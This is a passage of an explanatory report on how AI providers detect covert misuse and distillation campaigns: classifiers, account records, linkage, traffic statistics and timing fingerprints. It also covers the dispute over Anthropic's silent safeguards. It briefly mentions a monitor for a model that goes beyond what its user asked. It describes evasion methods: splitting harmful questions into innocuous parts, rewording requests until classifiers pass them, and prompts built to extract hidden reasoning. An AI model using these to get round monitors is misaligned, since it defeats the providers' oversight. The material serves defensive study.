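A request classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would allow all six questions, since none scores above 0.20. The conversation monitor would stop the fifth, although that question is harmless by itself.

By then the chatbot has answered the fourth question, which may be the only one the school cares about. A threshold of 0.4 would stop that answer too, but it would also stop more people who own a book with a separate spine and want to mend it. If the school can't accept either result, it could keep the threshold at 0.5 and make the chatbot's answers vaguer once the score passes 0.3.

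In practice, exchange classifiers and conversation monitors overlap. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier scores each piece of an answer in its full conversational context, so it may have access to the earlier turns. But a classifier with that access can still fail to connect the turns if its training examples all contained the harm in one place. Whether it recognises a task split into six parts depends on whether its makers trained it on such tasks.

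Rereading a conversation takes more computation as it grows. If every turn adds 500 tokens, six turns contain 3,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads everything each turn processes 10,500. After 100 turns, the conversation contains 50,000 tokens and the monitor has processed about 2.5 million. Providers can avoid most of this repeated work by caching, or storing the calculations for text the model has already processed. Cunningham and colleagues rely on caching to keep scoring an answer while the model writes it.

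A provider can also run the monitor alongside the conversation, as OpenAI sometimes does with its safety reasoner. The user doesn't have to wait for the monitor, but it may finish only after the user has read the answer.

OpenAI uses the same arrangement to watch for a different problem, a model that goes beyond what its user asked for. That monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It can't do this for some requests that developers send through OpenAI's API, because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can check each of those requests separately, but its monitor can't link them. A monitor for misuse would have the same problem wherever requests arrive without an identifier that links them.

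### The account

A user can evade the school's monitor without meaning to. Somebody who asks the first three questions on Monday and the other three in a new conversation on Tuesday might reach scores of 0.15 and 0.33. The school needs a record for each account to connect the six questions.

Brown, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, tested such a record with Sabbaghi and other colleagues in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). They first needed questions that weak models get wrong, strong models can answer, and models with safety training refuse. Only 50 of their 4,800 candidate biology questions qualified. The researchers had a model split these questions into innocent-looking parts, and did the same with similar questions that models answer freely. Models that refused nearly all of the whole questions answered many of the parts.

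They then used a measure called AUC to test how well a classifier could tell the two sets of parts apart. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. Llama Guard, a small open classifier, scored 0.60 on single parts, and training it on a fifth of the examples raised this to 0.76. The same training brought it to 0.89 on prompts that tried to trick a model into answering a whole question, so the parts were harder to recognise.

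Brown and colleagues simulated users who had each sent between 10 and 400 requests. Keeping only the most recent requests would lose older ones, and keeping all of them would overwhelm the classifier. So the system kept the 30 requests from each user that the trained Llama Guard scored as most suspicious, and gave them to a model that judged the user as a whole.

| Model that made the judgement | AUC on single requests | AUC on a user's record |
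|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at judging a record. This makes sense if judging a record is mostly about noticing how requests fit together, which takes more general ability than recognising a suspicious sentence. The trained Llama Guard had also already picked out the requests and put them in order, which made the larger model's task easier. The method stores little text and needs only one extra call to a model.

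An AUC of 0.86 is encouraging for research but far too low for automatic bans. It means a randomly chosen honest user would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmful one about 14% of the time, and honest users vastly outnumber harmful ones. Brown and colleagues also found that someone who anticipates the defence can still raise its false alarms considerably. Their simulated users were random collections of requests, without the habits of real customers. A real biologist who asks about one organism for months might look more like the study's harmful users than its harmless users did.

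OpenAI already uses account records, though it doesn't publish how accurate they are. Accounts that exceed certain risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for a programme for vetted professionals, or in serious cases suspend or ban the account. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI worries less about failing to block a single answer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

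A record can also change how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal standard that OpenAI can apply to users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Under this standard, the model refuses a broader range of dual-use requests. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for high-risk users in cybersecurity. The stricter standard seems a sensible use of a weak signal, because an honest user who is wrongly flagged loses some answers but keeps the account, and the provider doesn't have to apply the standard to everybody.

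Many people can share one account. A company that builds a study app on OpenAI's models may send requests from thousands of pupils through a single account. If one pupil misbehaves, OpenAI might restrict the whole app because of the account's record. If six pupils each ask one of the bookbinding questions, the record might look like evidence of a plot even though there is none. Companies can therefore attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can tell the app's users apart and act against one of them. The identifier is optional, and its reliability depends on the company that supplies it.

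Records like Brown and colleagues' are much better for detecting condensing than model distillation. A person collecting the parts of a dangerous method will probably send a few slightly suspicious requests, and keeping the top 30 preserves them. The homework company's 30 most suspicious requests are all algebra problems, so keeping them wouldn't reveal model distillation. To detect that company, a provider would have to record how many problems the account has sent and how similar they are.

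## How is a campaign spread over many accounts recognised?

If the homework company spread its million algebra problems over 10,000 accounts, each account would send a hundred, no more than a diligent pupil might, so counting requests per account would not reveal the campaign. The provider has to work out that the accounts belong together (account linkage) or notice something odd in its traffic as a whole.

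### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that open accounts in bulk and rent out access. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

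Other American companies made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini. It also reports that OpenAI, in a memo to the US Congress, accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. In April the White House alleged that such campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

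By September the numbers had grown a lot. Anthropic accused seven laboratories that month and gave totals for five of them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

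These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. The laboratories may have collected more, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

The remaining two cases involve methods that a count of exchanges can miss. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company. A provider can't find a campaign that uses purchased transcripts by studying the provider's own traffic, because the requests came from ordinary users who wanted the answers.

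In the same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI also made accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

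On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. It had first observed the campaign in early July. The operators hadn't broken OpenAI's encryption or entered its databases. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts.

### How firm are the attributions?

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used evidence from metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

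A match with an employee's profile means that the employee probably used Claude, but it doesn't by itself show that the employer was training a model, since engineers at rival companies have their own reasons to try Claude. Private curiosity doesn't explain 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, however. The MiniMax case seems the strongest of the three, because Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could observe the rest of it.

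Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic publishes descriptions of its evidence but not the evidence itself. OpenAI linked a core cluster of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Lambert similarly complains that Anthropic has published too few facts to be fully believable.

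The joint advisory adds the authority of three agencies, but it may provide less independent confirmation than it seems to. Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities, so part of the government's evidence may be Anthropic's own. The advisory's list of distilled models also can't be right as it stands. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the month after, and R1 had been out since the start of that year. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, or merged several periods into one.

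The published accounts give only one side. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a reply from the companies it names, and Z.ai did not answer Axios about the separate suspicion that GLM-5.2 was a copy of American models.

Most of this doubt concerns who was behind the campaigns and how much they gained. It is harder to doubt that somebody was collecting answers on a large scale, because the reported accounts had a combination of features that an honest customer has little use for. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that disguised where the requests came from.

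### Who is asking

Even without reading an account's requests, a provider knows how the customer pays, which network address the requests come from, when they arrive, and what metadata the customer's software attaches to them. Two accounts that share one of these details may belong to the same party, and a rarer detail is stronger evidence of a link.

Suppose the homework company runs 200 accounts on a service that has a million. The odds that two accounts picked at random both belong to the company are about 1 to 25 million. Suppose also that two of its accounts share a payment card 20% of the time, while other pairs do so once in a million. A shared card is then 200,000 times as likely within the campaign, so finding one raises the odds to 1 to 125. Suppose a shared network address is 500 times as likely within the campaign. If the two accounts share an address as well as a card, and the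 two clues are independent, the odds become 4 to 1.

Linking accounts is much easier when the provider already knows that one of them belongs to the company. The odds that any other account is part of the same campaign start at about 1 to 5,000, but a payment card shared with the known account is enough to raise them to 40 to 1. A careless request that reveals one account can therefore lead the provider to a large group.

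Once the provider has linked the accounts, it can combine the evidence from their requests. In the earlier example, a hundred accounts each sent one mildly suspicious request, and each stayed at odds of 1 to 83,000. If the provider knows that one party runs them all, and the requests are independent evidence, the odds rise to 828 to 1.

Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts by their identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It interpreted the timing as load balancing, or dividing work evenly among accounts so that none becomes a bottleneck.

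A high volume of requests can also make an account suspicious, but volume varies widely between campaigns. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 per account. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 requests a day. Those that Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests averaged about six, fewer than many office workers send in a morning.

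The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers compare each account's usage with the usage expected for its subscription. They also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed and accounts with the throughput of a large enterprise. The agencies say the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would produce patterns like these.

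Links between accounts can be misleading. Thousands of students may share one university's network address, so a provider that treated a shared address as proof that accounts belong together would mistake them for a single customer. Indirect links can also group unrelated accounts. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a simple program puts all three in one group, although A and C have nothing in common. With such a program, one mistaken link between two large groups merges them.

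Resellers cause a different problem, because a provider can be quite sure that one party operates a group of accounts and still not know whose requests they carry. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another reseller, which Anthropic found during a biology investigation, served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic says it tries to attribute the activity to a particular organisation before it acts, instead of treating every reseller account separately.

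### What is asked

Requests can link accounts that share no payment card or address, most plainly through repetition. Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. The repetition was less exact with the data analyst prompt discussed earlier, which Anthropic saw in many variations.

Another sign is that the accounts focus on the same few capabilities. The February campaigns concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Large numbers of unrelated accounts rarely switch together like this, although many honest customers do try a new model on its first day.

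Requests for the model's hidden reasoning are the most specific sign of the three. Anthropic caught one laboratory testing more than twelve thousand requests, each written to extract Claude's reasoning in a different way. Most failed, and the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

OpenAI has since published evidence that exact reasoning traces are worth extracting. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained copies of one student model on different material. Copies trained on exact reasoning traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries of the reasoning and final answers.

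Evidence from prompts and evidence from account details can support each other. A hundred accounts that use the same prompt template might belong to separate people who copied it from an online tutorial, but the tutorial would not explain why the accounts also shared six payment cards.

### How companies pool indicators

Distillers can divide a campaign among providers as well as among accounts. According to Anthropic, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it built security puzzles from public collections of software flaws, had another American company's leading model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. The other company would have seen requests to solve puzzles and Anthropic would have seen requests to grade solutions, neither of which looks much like a campaign to copy hacking skill.

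Companies can share *indicators*, which are details that might identify the same operator elsewhere. For the dating-app studio described earlier, Anthropic published several web domains, a network address and the names of mobile apps. Another provider can search its own logs for these without seeing Anthropic's conversations. The same report lists no indicators for its distillation cases, though Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. In some of the February cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic attribute the campaigns.

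Suppose one party in 100,000 is a distiller. One provider's evidence multiplies the odds that a particular party is a distiller by 300, and another provider's independent evidence multiplies them by 400. Separately, the providers reach odds of about 1 to 333 and 1 to 250, and neither has much reason to act. Their combined evidence multiplies the odds by 120,000, which brings them to about 1.2 to 1. But before they can combine their evidence, the providers need a shared indicator to know that they are looking at the same party.

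Many customers reach a model through a cloud platform or an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. NSA, CISA and FBI write that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. The model's provider then sees the requests, while the aggregator knows who paid for them. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to correlate activity with one another.

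Outsiders can't easily judge how well the pooling works, because Anthropic doesn't report how many campaigns it found through a partner's indicator, or how often an indicator pointed to the wrong customer. Indicators such as network addresses also go out of date, because an operator can replace them far more easily than it can change its reasons for wanting the data.

### Comparing a batch with ordinary traffic

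If payment, network and device details fail to connect the accounts, the provider can still examine their requests. Researchers have been trying to detect copying from requests alone since before chatbots were common. PRADA, a detector that Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, examined the sequence of queries from each account and raised an alarm when the distances between queries no longer resembled those of normal use. It relied on the idea that a copier's queries may look ordinary individually but have an unusual distribution.

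Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, kept that idea but applied it to a window of traffic, which can contain requests from one account or thousands. They represent each request as a list of numbers, or vector, as described earlier, and measure how similar two vectors x and y are with

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

This is 1 when the requests have the same vector and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number σ determines how close two requests must be to count as similar, and the researchers average over four settings of it. The test statistic, *maximum mean discrepancy* or MMD, compares a batch of new requests with a reference batch of ordinary ones:

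MMD² = (average k within the reference batch) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 × (average k between the two)

Suppose ordinary requests have an average similarity of 0.2. If the new batch is ordinary, all three averages are about 0.2 and the result is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. A batch of algebra problems might have an average similarity of 0.5 within itself and 0.2 with the reference batch, which gives 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3, even if no single problem looks strange.

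The researchers set the threshold for suspicion by comparing many pairs of ordinary batches and taking the value that only 5% of the pairs exceeded, which required no examples of attacks. They then scored each new batch by averaging its comparisons with 20 reference batches. This averaging is probably why only 0.3% of ordinary batches caused false alarms instead of 5%, because an average fluctuates less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

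They tried the test on fourteen pairings of attack requests with ordinary ones, and adapted six older methods to the same conditions. Two of those methods are shown here for comparison. The Mahalanobis method scores individual requests by how far they lie from typical ones.

| Method | False alarms | Caught at 5% attack requests | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
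| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis method caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it would also flag about one ordinary batch in seven. The comparison is partly unfair to PRADA, which performed poorly but was never designed for mixed traffic from many users. MMD easily found attacks that used templates or kept to one field, such as medicine. Attack requests drawn from encyclopedia text were harder to detect when they made up a small share of the traffic, because they resembled the normal requests.

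A window that triggers the alarm may contain a thousand innocent requests and seventy-five from a distiller. The test doesn't identify which requests are the distiller's, so the provider still has to find them. As noted earlier, the test also raised far more false alarms on whole weeks of real chat.

### Accounts that change topic together

Khilar tried to detect such campaigns by looking for groups of accounts whose interests shift in the same direction. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar developed the method on about a million user messages from 98,331 scrambled network addresses, which stood in for accounts. Khilar then froze the method and tested it once on 17 later weeks of data, adding one of the simulated 50-account campaigns described earlier to each week.

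The monitor summarises each account's requests for the week as a vector and subtracts what the ordinary traffic of the previous four weeks would predict. What remains, y, describes how the account's interests differ from the usual mix. For every two accounts a and b, the monitor then calculates

C_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|)

The similarity is 1 if the two accounts differ from the norm in exactly the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths |y_a| and |y_b| removes the effect of how far each account is from the norm. The monitor also sets every account's similarity to itself to 0, so an account can't stand out merely by having unusual interests.

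That last step makes weak coordination visible. In a group of K accounts where each pair has a similarity of c, the strength of the shared direction (the largest eigenvalue of the table of similarities) is (K − 1) × c. Three friends all writing about medieval Norway, with a similarity of 0.6, score 1.2, while fifty campaign accounts with a similarity of only 0.1 score 4.9. A lone historian scores 0, even if their requests are far stranger than those of any account in either group.

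Ordinary users also coordinate, as the homework example showed, so the monitor compares its most suspicious group with the most suspicious groups from past weeks. It raises an alarm only if the new group stands out from them.

In the 17 later weeks, Khilar's detectors caught plain campaigns, which sent problems from a public mathematics collection, in 86 to 100% of weeks. The false alarm rate was about 2%, roughly twice the target. When ordinary requests made up half of each account's traffic, the detector based on shared direction caught the campaign in 50 to 96% of weeks, depending on the setting. Two related detectors caught plain campaigns almost as often as this one did, but caught none of the mixed ones.

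An alarm identifies only some of a campaign's accounts. In the development data, the groups one detector flagged consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts but contained only 12 to 31% of the campaign. Khilar recommends treating an alarm as a lead for human reviewers and combining it with other ways of linking accounts. When 30% of a campaign's accounts were already known, the same table of similarities was enough to recover 96 to 100% of the whole campaign, though under favourable conditions, with thresholds chosen in hindsight and the size of the campaign known.

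The monitor cannot determine the purpose of the coordination it detects. When Khilar simulated a customer running a standard mathematics test on the model from ten accounts, the shared-direction detector raised an alarm in every later week. With three accounts, it did so in 34% of weeks. Companies run such tests before choosing a model, and from the requests alone they look just like distillers. Problems written by people also set off an earlier version of the monitor more often than model-generated ones, which contradicted Khilar's original idea that it was detecting machine-made training data.

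The simulated campaigns were unrealistically large compared with the traffic around them. They made up 14% to 50% of each week's accounts, whereas a campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. When campaign accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was reliable without raising too many false alarms. This is the most serious limit on the results, because large providers face these conditions.

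The reference data must also be free of campaign traffic. If a campaign is already under way while the provider calibrates its monitor, the monitor learns to treat that campaign as normal. When Khilar tested this, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%. The provider can partly protect against this by keeping frozen copies of older reference data and checking whether thresholds drift.

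Khilar recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed. This makes both the negative and the positive results easier to trust.

### What an undetected campaign gains

Missing a campaign matters less if it collects poor training data. Khilar therefore trained a small student model (360 million parameters) on the questions and answers that each simulated campaign would have collected, and tested it on school mathematics problems. Before this training, the student answered 3.5% of the problems correctly.

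After 3,000 requests from a plain campaign, the student's score rose by 10.4 percentage points. A campaign that mixed in an equal number of ordinary requests raised it by 7.6 points, since half its requests taught the student hardly any mathematics. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% of the plain campaign's gain. To stay hidden, the campaigns that escaped had to resemble ordinary users so closely that they ran short of useful questions.

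This is encouraging for providers, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one small student model and one test, and most of the answers the student trained on came from existing collections, not from a live teacher model. On a test of 400 problems, a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers.

The result also depends on the student lacking the skill. A slightly larger model that had already learned some mathematics gained 9.8 points from 100 problems, and no more from 900. It apparently needed only to learn how to present its answers, and traffic analysis could not find a campaign that small. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses start from strong models of their own, so they may also need relatively few examples for some skills. Long programming tasks probably take far more, judging by the number of exchanges the laboratories collected.

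### Traces of the software that hands out requests

A company with 200 accounts needs a program to decide which account sends the next request. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, calls this program the dispatcher and shows that it can leave a pattern in the provider's logs. Khilar's method uses only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished, so the content of the requests doesn't matter.

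Suppose the homework company runs eight copies of its collecting program, which share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request from a randomly chosen account, waits for the answer, and then sends the next request from another account. No more than eight requests can therefore be in progress at once, whereas 40 unrelated customers would sometimes all be busy at the same time.

Khilar measures this by dividing the variance (the amount of fluctuation) of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances of the individual accounts:

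R = Var(N) / Σ Var(X_i)

Here X_i is the number of requests in progress on account i, and N is the total for the group. Independent accounts give an R of 1. If each of the eight copies is busy 80% of the time, the total has a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Each copy uses any given account 2% of the time (80% divided by 40), so each account has a variance of 8 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.157, and the forty variances add up to about 6.27. R is then 1.28 / 6.27, or roughly 0.2, far below what unrelated customers would produce.

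The same logs can show how many copies are running. If each copy takes four seconds to get an answer and then pauses for one, it sends one request every five seconds, so a group sending three requests a second must be running fifteen copies.

Khilar mainly proposes using timing to find the rest of a group after another alarm has identified some of its accounts. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked the remaining ones against unrelated accounts within 20 minutes. For several common kinds of dispatcher, the AUC (the chance that a group member ranks above an outsider) was between 0.92 and 1.00, both on a test system with 742 accounts and in real traffic from a commercial service with 1,611 to 3,069 accounts. For other dispatchers the AUC was 0.64 to 0.81, and for one set of software agents it was 0.5, no better than chance.

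A group is harder to find when none of its members are known. Khilar calculates that a strong pattern among 100,000 accounts should become visible after about 3.4 hours, and that the time needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In the real traffic, however, the search failed to find the groups Khilar had planted. The timing analysis did find two genuine groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had sent almost exactly equal numbers of requests.

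A provider can also run an experiment to test whether one program is using several accounts. For each request from a suspected group, it decides at random, with even odds, whether to hold back the end of the answer for 0.15 seconds. If one program is using two of the accounts, a delay on one should make the next request on the other arrive slightly late. Because the provider randomises the delays itself, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce the same effect. The test delayed answers by 0.076 seconds on average, and Khilar recommends applying it only to accounts already under suspicion.

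These methods work best against campaigns that use standard software with its default settings. Khilar proves that some ways of organising a campaign's work produce timings identical to those of honest customers, so no test based on timing, including the coin test, can tell the campaign and the customers apart.

Even a perfect timing match doesn't show what the accounts are being used for. Khilar included a legitimate company that divided one list of jobs among ten accounts, and its accounts were the easiest to connect, with an AUC of 1.00. Reviewers who found that group would still have to read some of its requests, or ask the company what it was doing.

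## What can a provider do once it suspects distillation, and does it work?

A provider that suspects the homework company usually has to act before it is certain, and it has other options besides closing accounts. Each response hinders the company in a different way, but some also give the company information. For example, if the company learns which requests set off a classifier, it can reword them until they pass.

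| Response | What a distiller loses | What an honest user notices | What it reveals about the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer | No answer | That it flagged this request |
| Fallback with a notice | The stronger model's answer | A notice, and perhaps a weaker answer | The same as a refusal |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | The steps behind every answer | Less to check the model's work against | Nothing, because it applies to everybody |
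| Altered answers | Part of each answer's value as training material | Worse answers, if the change is large | Little, unless the distiller has unaltered answers to compare |
| Account ban | The account | Loss of the service | That something about the account looked wrong, but not what |
| Identity checks | Cheap replacement accounts | Extra steps when signing up | Nothing |

### Refusal and fallback

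Refusing a request denies the distiller only one answer. The homework company's program can detect the refusal, delete it and send the problem again in different words. If the classifier flags a pupil by mistake, the pupil gets no help.

Falling back to another model is better for the pupil. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request as distillation, Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. The pupil would lose very little, because Opus 4.8 can handle school algebra.

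Fallback is also better suited to countering distillation than most other kinds of misuse. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whichever model writes them, so in biology the fallback model needs good safeguards of its own. The answers a distiller wants are mostly harmless, and their value depends on how much better the teacher is than the student. If a student solves 70% of a set of hard problems, replacing a teacher that solves 90% with one that solves 75% shrinks the gap from 20 points to 5. A student that already solves 80% might even get worse by imitating the substitute. Fallback therefore does most harm to the strongest rivals, while a weak student could still learn a great deal from either teacher.

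But Opus 4.8 is still a capable teacher. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic found in its own tests that a student trained on Opus 4.8's complete reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Fallback keeps distillers a generation behind, and it may not be able to do more than that.

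Fallback or refusal sometimes stops distillation even when the classifier wasn't designed to detect it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that a rival developer tried to use Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking ability, and that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards stopped the attempt. The classifier only had to recognise the subject of the requests, which is much easier than recognising a distillation campaign. This wouldn't work for algebra or general programming, because a provider can't restrict those subjects without losing most of its customers.

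Telling users when fallback happens makes it less effective against distillation. If the classifier catches 80% of the homework company's million problems, the company knows which 800,000 answers came from the weaker model. It can discard them and train on the other 200,000, which are no worse in quality. If the provider hid the switch, the company might unknowingly train on the weaker model's answers too.

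### The dispute over silent safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic hid a related safeguard, the limit on help with developing frontier language models. Fable 5's system card described it, but the launch post didn't mention it. Many news reports confused it with the distillation safeguard, probably because both target rival developers.

Fable 5 would keep answering these requests itself, but less effectively and without the user finding out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, quotes the system card. Anthropic named three possible methods: changing the user's prompt before the model processed it, shifting the model's internal activations, and adjusting a small part of its parameters. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

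That is only one request in about 3,300, but those requests would have been concentrated among a few customers. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to at least 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, it would still have weakened at least 3%, so a laboratory in that group would have had good reason to doubt any disappointing answer.

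Anthropic said it did not make the safeguard visible partly so that it could release the model sooner. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives.

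*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the security argument for silence, although it mostly criticizes the policy. Automated attacks on classifiers improve by trial and error. A notice shows the attacker which attempts failed, while a slightly worse answer is much harder to score. The essay also raises the question of why, if silence makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity, where the danger seems greater.

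One commenter on the essay doubted that silently weakening answers would fool a state or a large company for long, because it could study the pattern and then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another replied that someone who had never seen Fable 5's full ability at AI research might find a weakened version hard to recognise. The second commenter may be right about a single answer, but a large laboratory with hundreds of answers could test the advice in its own training runs, which a graduate student usually can't afford to do. Silence would then work best against people with few resources, whom Anthropic had least reason to fear.

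The main objection was that users couldn't tell whether the safeguard had affected them, so they couldn't report its mistakes. According to the essay, users' complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more accurate. The safeguard could also have grown to cover more subjects without outsiders noticing.

Safety researchers were especially worried, because much of their work involves training language models and examining their internals. Several told the essay's author that they couldn't work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. So the uncertainty affected far more than 0.03% of traffic. The essay also objects that withholding a company's best research tool from competitors, academics and open-source developers makes it harder for anyone else to catch up.

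Anthropic backed down within days. It apologised and told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests about frontier model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. According to a comment on the essay, the new version also flagged more legitimate work, the outcome Anthropic had hoped to avoid.

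The critics had the better argument, because the loss of trust was immediate and the extra security was speculative. A similar objection applies to secretly giving suspected distillers a weaker model. This would spoil their training data, but it would also give worse answers to every honest customer the classifier flagged by mistake, and those customers would not know to complain.

### Protecting the reasoning

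Most providers already hide the full reasoning trace from all users and return a summary or only the final answer. Because this applies to everyone, the provider doesn't have to guess who is a distiller, and there is no classifier to probe. OpenAI notes that extracted reasoning can also reveal information that the model withheld from its final answer, so hiding the trace protects more than training data.

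Anthropic's tests suggest that summaries reduce what a student learns. According to 许, students trained on summaries of Opus 4.8's reasoning scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while those trained on complete traces scored 80.4%. How much the 8.6-point difference matters depends on the student's score before training, which 许 doesn't give. Summarising removed more than half of the gain from complete traces if the student started at 65%, but only about a fifth if it started at 40%.

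Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, complains that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them when they let a model work alone on long tasks. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that the model has stopped following instructions. Without it, a user may notice only after the model has deleted something.

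A provider that hides a model's reasoning from users must still make it available to the model later. In a long task, Claude reasons, requests information, and continues from where it left off when the information arrives. Anthropic's API therefore returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block" that the developer can't read. The developer's software sends the block back with the next request so that Claude can read it.

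Distillers exploited this arrangement by tampering with the conversation around the block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes the defence. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and rejects the request if anything has changed. Developers can instead have the affected blocks removed, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens to make up for it.

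The check compares two versions of a conversation without assessing the user's intentions, so Anthropic can publish the rule in full, and a distiller learns nothing useful from an error message. But the check also catches honest developers who rewrite earlier messages, most often to shorten a conversation that has grown too long. Anthropic offers other ways to do this, but developers have to change their software to use them.

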